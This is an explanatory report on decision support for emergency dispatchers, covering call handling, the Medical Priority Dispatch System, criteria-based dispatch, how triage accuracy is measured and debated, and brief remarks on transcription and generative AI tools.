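# Decision support for emergency dispatchers: protocol software, dispatch computers and generative AI

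## How an emergency call is handled and how accuracy is measured

Emergency dispatch means answering calls to numbers such as 999, 911 and 112, judging how urgent each one is, and sending help. The call-taker questions the caller, and the dispatcher assigns and sends vehicles. Most British ambulance services give these jobs to different people, but some combine them, according to RCEMLearning's *Emergency Operations Centre*, a teaching page for emergency doctors. Medical researchers often use "dispatcher" for call-takers too. In the Danish study *Medical dispatchers’ perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*, for example, the medical dispatchers are nurses and paramedics who question callers, while separate "technical dispatchers" send the vehicles.

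Both jobs use software. A dispatch protocol is a fixed set of questions and rules for turning a caller's answers into a priority and a response. Protocol software shows the questions on screen, records the answers and computes the priority. Computer-aided dispatch (CAD) logs each incident, locates callers and vehicles, and either helps the dispatcher choose a vehicle or chooses one itself. The newest kind of software transcribes or translates the call, or checks it for signs of a particular illness. These kinds of software can overlap. In Copenhagen, as *Why and when citizens call for emergency help* describes, the protocol is part of the CAD, which suggests a default response once the call-taker has chosen one of 38 categories of problem and a priority from A to E.

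### From the ringing phone to the hospital

A call-taker first finds out where the patient is, in case the line drops. The *EOC Call Handling Procedure* (2026) of England's South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb) sets out the steps. For a landline, a data service puts the billing address on the call-taker's screen, while for a mobile the screen at first shows only a rough area. Within about 25 seconds the handset sends its own satellite or Wi-Fi position, which can reduce the radius of that area from some 3,000 metres to about 5. The call-taker must still have the caller repeat the address in full, even where the software has filled it in. *Geospatial Computer-Aided Dispatch*, a white paper from the mapping company Esri, points out that the phone may be near the emergency rather than at it.

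All of this can fail because of one missing digit in an address. The Washington Examiner's *911 operator in DC put on leave* reported on a call at about 10:05 one morning for a woman who was unconscious and not breathing. The dispatcher sent the crew to 122 I Street SE instead of 1222, which was over a mile away. The centre learned of the mistake at 10:13 and sent responders out again at 10:16, but the woman died.

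The address data inside the CAD can also be wrong. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Darryl Johnson Prevention of future deaths report* (2026) concerns an ambulance crew in the east of England who went to the wrong address, got no answer and called the fire service to force entry. Nobody was there, and the ambulance service closed the incident. The service told the coroner that the addresses and coordinates in its CAD's map database are not always accurate. Ordnance Survey (2026), the mapping agency that supplies the database, replied with a list of corrections and a timetable.

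The call-taker next asks questions to identify patients who may die within minutes. SECAmb tells call-takers to assume a cardiac arrest on every call until the answers rule it out. They ask whether the patient is conscious and whether the patient is breathing in and out normally. If both answers are no, the call-taker starts giving instructions for chest compressions. Any doubt about the breathing counts as a no. Before opening the full protocol, the call-taker picks a "nature of call" from a list. Each entry has a provisional priority, so that a vehicle can set off early for the most critical patients.

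The error at this stage is failing to recognise a condition. In March 2023 the Office of the D.C. Auditor's *Auditor Calls for Transparency on D.C. 911 Calls* (2023) made public a call in which the call-taker failed to recognise a medical emergency. The resident died of cardiac arrest. The caller said that a roommate was on the floor and did not respond to his name. The call-taker never asked about breathing in more than two minutes of conversation, according to WTOP's *Audit report calls for more transparency from DC’s troubled 911 call center* (2023).

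Protocol software then leads the call-taker through the remaining questions to a code, which determines the call's priority. English services use either the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a commercial, fully scripted protocol, or NHS Pathways, a British one. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) gives a response-time standard for each of four categories. Crews should reach category 1 patients, whose lives are in danger, in an average of 7 minutes, and category 2 patients in an average of 18. Nine in ten category 3 patients should get a response within two hours, and nine in ten category 4 patients within three. A patient placed one category too low can therefore wait hours instead of minutes. The clock for category 1 starts no later than 30 seconds after the phone network first tries to connect the call, even if no one has yet recognised the danger. For the other categories,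 the limit is 240 seconds.

A call-taker can follow the script exactly and still arrive at the wrong priority. Browne Jacobson's *Reports to prevent future deaths*, a law firm's digest of coroners' reports, describes deaths that exposed a gap in the protocol of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which took no account of blood-thinning drugs when ranking a head injury that kept bleeding. Call-takers may also ask fewer questions when calls are queuing. When five or more calls are waiting at SECAmb and the oldest has waited over two minutes, team leaders bring in an "emergency rule", under which call-takers ask only the opening questions about threats to life and, if the answers settle nothing, leave the protocol early. The priority can also change until a vehicle arrives. NHS England lets services hold back certain category 2 calls for up to 5 minutes so that a clinician can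 pick out those worth a second assessment. Services can normally hold the selected calls for another 10 minutes while they wait for that assessment.

The CAD handles vehicle assignment. The Southwest Washington Regional Transportation Council's *Emergency Dispatch Functional Area* lists the basic functions for its region's centres: storing the current status of every vehicle, tracking those responding, and relaying the location and details to the crew. Many systems also recommend a unit, which Esri says they calculate from the type of call, the type of vehicle and the response area. The accuracy of the stored vehicle positions and statuses limits how good the recommendation can be.

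An incident can also get lost at this stage if a computer fails, so NHS England requires call-handling software to save each log automatically and keep a backup in a separate place. It can also get lost if two calls about the same patient are not linked. *Robert Fray* (Bennett, 2024), a coroner's report from Birmingham, describes such a case. Staff at a dialysis centre rang three times over about four hours because Mr Fray had symptoms of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the third call, at 22:17, they said that the centre was closing and he was going home. At 23:05 a neighbour rang to report that he was worse. The automated duplicate checker compared locations within 250 metres and ignored names, so it did not link the neighbour's call to the others. The ambulance reached the closed dialysis centre at 23:46 and Mr Fray's home at midnight.

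While a crew is on its way, the call-taker may stay on the line and give pre-arrival instructions, which are first-aid directions for the caller, such as how to do chest compressions. Protocol software supplies the wording. Withholding an instruction can also be an error. For example, some patients have a recorded decision against resuscitation, but SECAmb forbids call-takers to follow it in cases of choking, hanging or suicide. A call-taker who followed it in one of these cases would wrongly withhold chest compressions.

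The last step is handover, which happens more than once. Copenhagen's call-takers can forward further details to the crew as digital notes, according to *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*. In the Netherlands, the call-taker's entries go into both the dispatch system and the ambulance's digital run sheet, according to *A tailored e-learning program to improve handover*. If the patient needs hospital, the crew phones the dispatch centre, the centre phones the emergency department, and the ambulance sends a short version of the run sheet. The crew then hands over in person. Facts can be lost at any of these stages. The crew that finally reached Mr Fray neither warned the hospital in advance nor mentioned suspected sepsis on arrival, and he stayed in a waiting area for more than fifteen hours until someone found him unconscious.

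### Scripts, alerts and generated text

The three kinds of software do different things, but what they show the call-taker matters just as much for safety.

Protocol software follows a fixed script of questions and instructions that people wrote and approved before any call came in, so a service can read the whole script and trace each path through it. Its typical fault is an omission, like the missing question about blood thinners.

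With an alerting tool, call-takers choose their own words. The tool estimates how likely a given condition is from the call's audio or transcript, and shows a warning when that probability passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms.

A generative assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. It writes a new summary, suggested question or instruction for each call, and nobody checks the text before it appears. A summary might record that the patient is breathing when the caller described occasional gasps, and it would read as smoothly as a correct one. Live transcription is easier to check because it can be compared with a recording. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, lists Nashville's emergency centre as a user of live transcription since June 2024, and Orleans Parish in Louisiana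 as a user of live translation as well.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

To measure accuracy, researchers compare the decision made during the call with what turned out to be wrong with the patient. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 calls.

| | Patient seriously ill | Patient not seriously ill | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Lower priority | 10 | 630 | 640 |
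| All calls | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill patients whom the system identified: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly left at lower priority: 630 of 900, or 70%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of high-priority calls that really were serious: 90 of 360, or 25%.

Over-triage means giving a call a higher priority than the patient's condition called for, and under-triage means giving it a lower one. The rates depend on the denominator. Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015), in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, count over-triage as a share of high-priority dispatches and under-triage as a share of the rest. On the invented figures, that gives 270 of 360, or 75%, and 10 of 640, or 1.6%. Over-triage can also be counted as a share of patients who did not need high priority, and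 under-triage as a share of those who did, which gives 270 of 900, or 30%, and 10 of 100, or 10%. Both under-triage rates count the same ten patients, but 1.6% makes the service sound much safer than 10% does.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity is used to detect a condition that affects only 10 callers in 1,000. It detects 9 of them and raises 297 false alarms, so about 3 alerts in 100 are right. For rare emergencies such as cardiac arrest, a call centre can therefore learn little from sensitivity alone about how many false alarms its staff would handle on a shift.

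Measured accuracy also depends on which calls a study includes. Researchers who start from ambulance records of confirmed cardiac arrests can count the arrests that call-takers missed, but they cannot calculate specificity because their sample leaves out calls about patients who were not in cardiac arrest. Bohm and Kurland (2018), in their systematic review *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, object that researchers often calculated specificity within a selected group rather than among all callers without the condition. They did not pool the studies for this reason and because definitions of over- and under-triage differed.

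### Deciding who was seriously ill

Filling in the table requires knowing which patients were seriously ill. The evidence used to decide this is called the reference standard, and there are several possible standards. Suppose a man with chest pain is given high priority, and his pulse and blood pressure are normal when the crew arrives. The crew gives him aspirin, and the hospital finds a heart attack. His high priority was over-triage if judged by vital signs on arrival, but correct if judged by the hospital diagnosis. If the standard is paramedic treatment, the answer depends on whether aspirin counts as urgent treatment. The reverse may happen with a woman who has very low blood sugar. She is unconscious when the crew arrives, wakes after an injection of glucose, and is well enough by the time a hospital doctor sees her that the record suggests a minor problem.

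Changing the standard for who counts as seriously ill can change every score, even if call-takers do nothing differently. Suppose that, based on hospital diagnoses, 70 more patients are counted as seriously ill in addition to the 100 in the table, 40 of them among the high-priority calls and 30 among the others. Positive predictive value rises from 25% to 36%, because 130 of the 360 high-priority calls now count as correct. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 76%, because those 130 calls cover only part of the 170 seriously ill patients.

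Researchers use different standards to measure accuracy. The stroke studies in Bohm and Kurland's review used the hospital's final diagnosis, and the cardiac arrest studies used what the ambulance crew recorded. The Finnish study *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* used the crew's own priority assessment. *Assessing the appropriateness of helicopter emergency medical services for non-traumatic emergencies*, from Japan, combined final diagnoses with a doctor's later review. Standards also differ in studies of newer tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* left one study out of its pooled estimates because that study judged triage by the care patients used in the following 48 hours.

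Dami and colleagues argue for judging call-takers against the crew's findings, because by the time a hospital doctor examines the patient, time and treatment have changed the patient's condition. A call-taker should not be marked down because the paramedics' treatment worked. This seems right for judging priority, but less so for judging whether a call-taker recognised a stroke, since the crew can be mistaken too. The crew's findings can also differ from the patient's condition during the call, because patients get better or worse while the ambulance travels. The severity score that Dami and colleagues used records the patient's worst state at any point in the mission, so if a patient collapses on the way to hospital, the call-taker can appear to have made an error. Some apparent under-triage is deliberate, as when a dying patient in palliative care does not need an ambulance sent with sirens.

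### Accuracy, staff behaviour and patient outcome

An accurate tool may make no difference to how a call is handled. An alert that appears after the call-taker has already recognised the cardiac arrest adds no information, and staff who have seen many false alarms may dismiss a true one. Staff may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A service can measure accuracy by silent running, which means running the tool on live calls while hiding its output from staff. To measure how the tool affects staff behaviour, the service has to show them the output and record how often they recognise the condition, how soon they start giving instructions, and how often they overrule the tool when it is right and when it is wrong.

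Patient outcomes have to be measured separately, because they also depend on what happens after the call. Mr Fray's ambulance went to the wrong place, but the coroner found that prompt treatment after his first hospital observations would still have prevented his death. In the Johnson case, a crew with the right address might have reached the patient while he was alive, but it remained unclear whether he would have survived. Dami and colleagues write that under-triage would ideally mean a wrong priority that affected the patient's outcome, but concede that this is often subjective and hard to measure. Deaths that depend on how a call is handled are also rare, so a study needs far more calls to detect a change in survival than to estimate sensitivity. It also needs comparable calls handled without the tool, preferably with random assignment of calls to the two groups.

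## The Medical Priority Dispatch System

The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) scripts nearly everything a call-taker says, from medical questions to first-aid instructions. Jeff Clawson, medical director of the Salt Lake City Fire Department, released it in 1979. The idea came from hospital practice, according to the Journal of Emergency Dispatch's *IAED Membership Through The Years*. A senior colleague had shown Clawson a set of cards that grouped symptoms and listed what to check for each group.

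The Los Angeles Times' *Fire Dept. Begins Overhaul of Medical Emergency System* describes the system in 1988, when Los Angeles hired Clawson to install it. The city was sending paramedics to most of its 200,000 medical calls a year, so they were sometimes giving first aid when someone called about a heart attack. Clawson's remedy was a file of 32 alphabetized cards, from "abdominal pain" to "unknown problem (man down)". Each card had questions to ask, instructions for the caller and the level of help to send. For a stabbing, the call-taker asked whether the attacker was still there and whether the bleeding was out of control, then told the caller to press on the wound and leave any weapon alone. Clawson credited Phoenix with starting priority dispatch and claimed to have invented only the format.

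Two linked organisations in Salt Lake City now run the system. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, a non-profit usually called the Academy, writes and approves the questions, codes and instructions. Priority Dispatch Corp owns the protocol and licenses it to call centres along with software, training and auditing tools (*Executive Summary*, Priority Dispatch Corp, 2018). Services may not alter the questions or codes, but they can propose changes to the Academy. Version 11 drew on more than 400 proposals, according to *Determinant Codes Versus Response* (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001), an extract from the system's textbook.

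At first, call-takers read from the cards and typed the result into the CAD by hand. *The Evolution Of Dispatch* (Barrus and Murray, 2025) describes how software replaced the cards. Clawson hired two programmers, who wrote a version for early Macintosh computers. Richard Saalsaa, who ran a CAD company, had got into copyright trouble by starting a computer version independently. In 1990 he agreed to merge his company with Clawson's and began connecting the protocol to the CAD systems of the time. The resulting software is called ProQA. *The Protocol's Direct-Design 'Attributes'* (Shmynets and Murray, 2026) reports that services keep the cards mainly for training and backup, and that more than 4,307 centres use the Academy's protocols. That count appears to include its fire and police protocols.

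### One call through the protocol

Suppose a woman calls because her husband, aged 58, has chest pain. The call-taker gets the address, then asks for the main complaint, the patient's age, and whether he is conscious and breathing. He is awake and breathing, so the call-taker selects chest pain, which was card 10 in the old file and has the same number in the software.

The key questions for chest pain check for signs that make a heart attack more likely. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) lists them: the patient is not alert, is clammy or changing colour, has difficulty speaking between breaths, or has a history of heart attack or angina. The key questions on each card have run in order of medical importance since a revision in 1990, according to *Evolution Of The Now Advanced Medical Priority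 Dispatch System* (Miko, 2024). The call-taker reads each question as written. If the caller does not understand, the call-taker may add a clarifying phrase, shown on screen in maroon. Blue text is for the call-taker only.

If the wife answers no to all of these, the software produces the code 10-C-3. The 10 is the card, C is the level, Charlie, and 3 is the entry within that level for patients aged 35 or over who are breathing normally. If she had said he was clammy, the code would have been one level higher, at Delta.

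The levels look like a ladder of severity, but Clawson and Dernocoeur write that they are not one. Each level combines a judgement about how fast help must arrive with a judgement about how skilled the crew must be. Basic life support crews can splint, bandage and give other simple treatment, while advanced life support crews can also give drugs and read heart tracings. Clawson and Dernocoeur give one service's usual responses as an example:

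| Level | Usual response in the example service |
|---|---|
| Echo | Nearest vehicle of any kind and an advanced crew, all with lights and siren |
| Delta | Basic and advanced crews, the advanced crew always with lights and siren |
| Charlie | Advanced crew, usually without lights and siren, and a basic ambulance without them |
| Bravo | Nearest basic crew, usually with lights and siren |
| Alpha | Basic ambulance without lights and siren |
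| Omega | Referral elsewhere, for example to a poison centre, or a special response |

A Charlie patient therefore usually needs a skilled crew more than a fast one, and a Bravo patient the reverse.

Each service's doctors and managers decide in advance what to send for each code. The Academy's generic response to 10-C-3 is one advanced life support ambulance without lights and siren, but a service may choose something else. In 2001 the protocol had 296 codes, each of which could in theory have had its own response, but the average service used only about three different responses. Call-takers may send more help than planned, but may send less only if the patient has improved, so their departures from the plan tend towards over-triage.

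Even so, a service that adopts the protocol can make far fewer journeys with lights and siren. Clawson and Dernocoeur reproduce figures from the Tualatin fire district in Oregon, which introduced priority dispatch in 1985. Crews used lights and siren for all 905 cases in the period before the change, and for 406 of 1,057 (38%) afterwards. Response time rose by 27 seconds, to 4 minutes 58 seconds.

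While the ambulance is on its way, the software shows instructions for the caller. For chest pain these can include giving the patient aspirin, which helps to stop a clot from growing. The Academy added checks and instructions for aspirin in 2007. Its researchers later examined 44,141 calls about chest pain and heart problems at three centres in the United States and Britain. Barrus and Murray report that call-takers completed the aspirin procedure in 69.8% of these calls, and that the main obstacle in the rest was a lack of available aspirin.

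### What a compliance score measures

Because the script is fixed, a reviewer can check afterwards whether the call-taker followed it. The Academy began collecting these checks on paper in 1983. Clawson and Saalsaa later turned the paper form into a program called AQUA, which takes data directly from ProQA. Their patent, *Method and system for evaluating the performance of emergency medical dispatchers* (Clawson and Saalsaa, 2000), describes a way to grade how closely a call-taker follows the protocol. The reviewer marks a finished call against the form, and the program turns the marks into a score and a compliance report. A service can use the reports to find a call-taker who skips questions, or a question that many call-takers get wrong.

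A high score does not mean that the patient got the right priority. When the head-injury script did not cover blood-thinning drugs, a call-taker who followed it word for word could have earned full marks and still given the patient the wrong priority. The score also does not measure whether the caller described the patient correctly or whether the service had planned a sensible response to the code.

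To find those errors, a service has to match its codes with what crews or hospitals found. If compliance scores show that call-takers follow the script closely but priorities are still often wrong, the cause is probably the script, the callers' information or the response plan. If call-takers often depart from the script, the service cannot tell whether it would have worked.

### Studies of accuracy

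Bohm and Kurland searched for research from 2012 to 2017 on how accurately dispatch systems of any type identify urgent patients or particular illnesses. They found 18 studies, and rated one moderate, four low and thirteen very low on GRADE, a standard scale for how much confidence evidence deserves. The ratings were low mainly because nearly all the studies looked back through existing records. A low grade means that the true accuracy could be well above or below the published figure.

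Only three of the 18 studies concerned MPDS or an adaptation of it. Clawson and other researchers tested the protocol's stroke questions in Salt Lake City against hospital diagnoses. Sensitivity was 86.4%, specificity 26.6% and positive predictive value 20.0%. These figures imply that about 175 of every 1,000 patients in the sample had a stroke, and that the questions would flag about 757 of the 1,000, including 151 of those with strokes. A call-taker who flagged everyone would be right 17.5% of the time, so an alert that is right 20% of the time adds very little. About one in ten of the patients not flagged still had a stroke.

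Researchers in Berlin developed a stricter stroke algorithm based on the one in MPDS. It identified only 53.3% of strokes, but 47.8% of its alerts were correct. The two studies used different patients, so they cannot establish which set of questions is better, but they show how differently two versions of a script can balance missed strokes against false alarms.

The largest of the three studies covered 211,473 consecutive ambulance dispatches in Perth, Australia. Sensitivity for time-critical conditions was 93.3%, but only 5.85% of the highest-priority dispatches were for patients whose condition was time-critical when the ambulance left the scene. Perth had translated the MPDS codes into three local priorities, so these figures depend on the local response plan as well as the MPDS questions.

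Other figures for MPDS vary widely. A 2006 Toronto study found sensitivity and specificity both between 66% and 69%, measured against a Canadian acuity scale. *Overtriage and undertriage in a prehospital system over 7 years* (Carenzo, Barra and colleagues, 2013) reported median over-triage of 10.0% and under-triage of 1.5% across 122,384 ambulance missions in Novara, Italy. For dispatch in general, *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints* cites over-triage rates from 23.4% to 78%. Differences in definition and reference standard probably explain much of this spread.

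Some of the favourable evidence comes from the protocol's own organisation. Clawson led the Salt Lake City stroke study and, with Academy colleagues, *Hospital-confirmed acute myocardial infarction* (2018). In the 2018 study, 89.9% of confirmed heart attacks had received a Charlie, Delta or Echo code. This measures sensitivity, so a protocol that gave every caller one of those codes would score 100%. Academy staff also wrote the 2025 letter by Scott and colleagues, which cites seven studies to show that higher codes go with more serious illness. Four of the seven studies share at least one author with the letter.

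### The Quebec dispute

*Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large independent test based on 96,099 dispatches around Quebec City, from mid-July to mid-December in 2021, 2022 and 2023. None of the researchers lists a post at the Academy or Priority Dispatch Corp. Call-takers in the region use the MPDS questions and codes, but a provincial committee assigns each code to one of five local priorities.

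The reference standard was the crew's decision about how to drive the patient to hospital. Provincial criteria class patients with signs such as low blood pressure or sudden confusion as unstable or potentially unstable, and crews treat all others as stable. The researchers counted a patient as urgent if the crew chose either of the two faster kinds of transport.

| Local priority | Meaning | Lights and siren on the way to the patient | Dispatches | Patients the crew found stable |
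|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Immediate threat to life | Always | 2,970 | 51% |
| P1 | High-priority emergency | Always | 36,278 | 67.5% |
| P3 | Urgent but stable | Crew decides | 36,641 | 85.9% |
| P4 | Less urgent | Never | 8,879 | 93.7% |
| P7 | Non-urgent | Never | 11,331 | 95.3% |

With P0, P1 and P3 counted as urgent, sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity 25.0%. Crews found the patient stable in 75.7% of urgent dispatches, and unstable or potentially unstable in 5.4% of non-urgent ones. The paper's over-triage and under-triage rates are these shares of dispatches, although the formulas in its methods section use patients as the denominator. Over-triage can also be high outside MPDS. Bohm and Kurland report that the Swiss criteria-based service studied by Dami and colleagues had 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage, also as shares of dispatches.

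Falls and the catch-all category "sick person" accounted for 683 of the 1,082 under-triaged patients. Their under-triage rates were lower than those for allergic reactions, diabetic problems, heart problems and overdoses, which Nicoletta and colleagues highlight as the complaints with the highest rates. Some of those high rates are based on very few patients: 10 of 71 non-urgent dispatches for heart problems were under-triaged, and 2 of 18 for overdoses. The response plan assigned an urgent priority to every call about chest pain, breathing difficulty, stroke, convulsions or unconsciousness, so sensitivity for these complaints was necessarily 100%.

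In June 2023 the provincial committee raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered the priority of 24. Sensitivity rose from 93.3% in 2021 to 95.5% in 2023, while specificity fell from 27.4% to 22.6%. The committee had in effect lowered the threshold for an urgent response, which trades specificity for sensitivity just as it does in an alerting tool.

The researchers also rescored the calls by MPDS level, counting Charlie, Delta and Echo as urgent and Alpha and Bravo as non-urgent. This grouping gave a sensitivity of 90.0%, a specificity of 32.6% and over-triage of 74.7%.

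Scott and colleagues replied that the study has "a major design flaw". They argue that Nicoletta and colleagues ignored real differences between three levels by lumping them together as urgent. They also object to judging a dispatch by what the crew finds. A 58-year-old man with chest pain needs a prompt assessment by an advanced crew whether or not he is having a heart attack, so sending that crew is right even if he turns out to be stable. His code, 10-C-3, does not call for a siren in any case.

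The objection to grouping the levels together is sound for the rescored MPDS figures. Charlie codes usually require skill more than speed, while many Bravo codes require speed. A fair test of urgency would separate codes that require lights and siren from those that don't, which would move many codes in or out of the urgent group. The 74.7% figure is therefore a poor measure of MPDS as its designers meant it to work. Academy researchers grouped the same three levels in their heart attack study, but there the levels shared a need for an advanced crew.

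The objection weakens the main result much less. Nicoletta and colleagues published the figures for each local priority separately. When they repeated the analysis without P3, the most mixed group, over-triage fell from 75.7% to 66.2%, so including P3 explains about ten percentage points. At P1, where crews must always use lights and siren, two-thirds of the patients were stable. Scott and colleagues do not discuss these results. The 51% at P0 is less reliable because the study included only patients whom crews took to hospital. It left out patients who died at the scene, which probably makes the P0 group look healthier than it was.

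Their chest pain example also fits the study badly. The provincial criteria list chest pain in a patient over 35 as a reason for faster transport. If the man in the example was still in pain when the crew arrived, and the crew applied the criteria, his urgent dispatch would count as correct. Yet crews classed 70% of chest pain patients as stable. Some of these patients were presumably younger or no longer in pain, but crews may also have disregarded the criteria when they thought the pain was harmless. If so, some of the apparent over-triage reflects how crews applied the criteria. Nicoletta and colleagues concede that they had no clinical data to check the crews' decisions against.

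Scott and colleagues are right that a call-taker does not make a mistake by sending help quickly to someone who may be having a heart attack. But over-triage matters whoever is to blame, because each journey with lights and siren adds to the risk of a crash, and each ambulance sent urgently to a stable patient is unavailable for someone else. If a dispatch counted as correct whenever it matched the risk the protocol assigns, crews' findings could never be used as evidence against the protocol.

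They advise Quebec to plan more than five types of response and to stop treating all codes within a level alike. The provincial committee already sets priorities code by code, as its 2023 changes show. The region's ambulances carry only basic life support paramedics, so it cannot send the advanced crew that a Charlie code calls for. Finer distinctions could still help decide how quickly to send an ambulance. Scott and colleagues note that MPDS has separate codes for older people who have been on the floor for one to two hours and those who have been there longer, because the risk of muscle damage grows with time.

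The reply shows that the rescored figures are unfair to MPDS, but it does not overturn the finding that most urgent dispatches around Quebec City went to patients whom crews judged stable. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the MPDS questions and how much to the local priorities. The study reports no compliance scores, so call-takers' departures from the script may also have contributed.

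### Whether patients do better

No controlled comparison in the published reviews shows that patients do better with MPDS than without it. *A systematic review of the evidence supporting the use of priority dispatch* (Wilson, Morrell and colleagues, 2002) found 20 papers with original data on prioritising ambulance calls, and very little evidence of an effect on patient outcome. The two high-quality papers that did support a benefit were about criteria-based dispatch, a looser kind of protocol in which call-takers choose their own wording. According to *Changes of triage by GPs during the course of prehospital emergency situations*, the Norwegian Knowledge Centre for the Health Services searched in 2011 for evidence on triage systems used before patients reach hospital and found no studies good enough for a meaningful evaluation.

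Later researchers have compared services before and after a change of protocol. Dong, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing an Emergency Medical Dispatch System to Improve Prehospital Diagnosis and Treatment*, studied 9,806 patients with heart attacks or unstable angina in areas served by 43 Chinese ambulance centres. They matched patients treated before and after MPDS was introduced by age, type of illness and other features. Among the matched patients, the median time from call to ambulance arrival fell from 20 minutes to 16. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 1.67 minutes. The time between the crew's arrival and the patient reaching hospital did not change.

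The Chinese study has no survival data, and its patients had all reached hospital alive. The researchers could not separate time on the call from time spent sending and driving the ambulance, so they could not tell where the minutes were saved. MPDS arrived in China together with a system for sharing information between ambulance services and hospitals, and other improvements between 2016 and 2020 may have contributed. One of the study's listed affiliations is a dispatch-industry body in Beijing.

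The Los Angeles Fire Department used MPDS for 25 years before replacing it in December 2014 with its own script, which had fewer questions at the start. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) compared 289 cardiac arrest calls from early 2014 with 308 from early 2015. All the call-takers in the first period held MPDS accreditation. Among callers fluent in English, the share of calls in which someone gave chest compressions on the call-taker's instructions rose from 50% to 60%. Among callers with limited English, it rose from 7 of 26 calls to 22 of 35.

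In the limited-English group, 3 of 26 patients survived to leave hospital under MPDS and 4 of 35 under the new script. These numbers are far too small to reveal a difference. The fire department that wrote the new script also employed some of the researchers, and staff knew the change was under scrutiny. Call-takers used a script in both periods, so the comparison cannot show how patients would have fared without one.

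## Criteria-based dispatch, NHS Pathways and police call-taking

With MPDS, a call-taker reads out scripted questions. Many European services instead use criteria-based dispatch, in which the protocol lists the signs that justify each priority and the call-taker decides what to ask, and in what order, to find out whether the patient has them. Because this takes clinical knowledge, the call-taker is usually a nurse or paramedic. NHS Pathways, the English health service's own system, is closer to MPDS because staff without clinical training follow an algorithm, though they also learn to add questions. Police call-takers have to judge how dangerous a situation is, and researchers have studied their decisions much less than those of medical call-takers.

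### Matching a complaint to listed signs

The Norwegian Index has a start page and 39 cards, most of which list symptoms with a priority for each. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) describes how call-takers in Oslo use it. The call-taker picks a card and reads down from the most urgent criterion until one fits the patient. That criterion sets the call's priority as red, yellow or green. For example, if a woman rings because her father has suddenly begun to slur his words, the call-taker sends the nearest ambulance with lights and siren, because sudden trouble with speech is a listed sign of stroke. The card is less help if he is only dizzy. The call-taker may ask whether he has had a stroke before or what medicines he takes, but no script requires these questions.

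Geneva's call-takers are nurses and paramedics with at least five years' field experience, and they also dispatch the ambulances. They find out what happened and where, check consciousness and breathing, choose one of 53 symptoms, and set one of five levels of urgency. Only 11 of the symptoms have their own list of criteria. For the other 42, call-takers set the level from their knowledge of a triage scale used in Swiss emergency departments. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* (Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues, 2020) compared 148,979 of these assessments with the severity score that crews recorded, the same score that Dami and colleagues used. Call-takers ordered lights and siren for 87.5% of the seriously ill patients (sensitivity) and withheld them for 47.3% of the others (specificity). Of the dispatches with lights and siren, 69.4% were for patients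 who were not seriously ill.

The results varied widely by complaint. For heart, circulation and breathing problems, sensitivity was 95.0% and specificity 21.6%. For abdominal, urinary, obstetric and back problems, sensitivity was only 55.0%, so nearly half of the seriously ill patients in that group got an ambulance without a siren. After accidents, about nine in ten dispatches with lights and siren were for patients who were not seriously ill. Larribau and colleagues think that call-takers were partly reacting to the circumstances of the accident rather than to the injury.

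Geneva had written criteria for some symptoms and not others. Sensitivity was 94.6% with criteria and 83.6% without, while specificity was 37.2% with them and 49.1% without. Larribau and colleagues concede that they cannot attribute these differences to the criteria, although they recommend writing more of them. Severity could also explain the differences, because the service had written criteria mainly for dangerous symptoms. Among patients whose symptoms had criteria, 37.5% were seriously ill, compared with 17.0% of the others, and severe illness is probably easier to recognise by telephone.

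Sweden also uses criteria-based dispatch, but its call-takers need no medical training beyond a 14-week course. They can ask a nurse to join the call or advise by chat, and the nurse then becomes responsible for the priority. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) compared 23,723 calls that call-takers handled alone in 2015 with 1,302 in which a nurse helped. The reference standard was the ambulance crew's first assessment. Call-takers alone gave top priority to 54.6% of the most urgent patients, compared with 29.6% when a nurse helped. Specificity was higher with a nurse, at 84.8% compared with 67.3%.

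This does not show that nurses made the decisions worse. Call-takers chose which calls to refer without any rules, and may well have referred the most confusing ones. Nurses also gave calls the top priority much less often (19.9% against 42.5%), which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity whatever the quality of their judgement. The study does show that adding a clinician to a call does not by itself ensure the service recognises the most urgent patients.

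### The protocol as protection

A criteria-based protocol is supposed to support clinical judgement, but staff may use it like a script. In 2022, Jamtli and colleagues interviewed 15 of Oslo's call-takers, 13 nurses and two paramedics. Many said that they applied the Index strictly and sent ambulances they thought unnecessary. They said they did this because they had been trained to treat the protocol as a procedure to follow, and because following it protected them if someone complained. One called it a "lifeline". Another quoted a supervisor as saying that "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance".

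Several of them said that this literal use of the protocol increased over-triage. Most thought over-triage was acceptable if it avoided under-triage, and said that managers rarely raised it. A missed stroke could lead to a complaint or an official inquiry, but they faced no consequences for sending an unnecessary ambulance.

The call-takers also had little chance to improve their judgement. They rarely learned what had been wrong with a patient, and the centre had stopped its annual review of each call-taker's calls because it was too busy. Norwegian rules require centres to answer 90% of calls within 10 seconds, so when calls were queuing, staff cut their current call short and asked less about medical history. They seldom had time to consult a colleague or the doctor on call.

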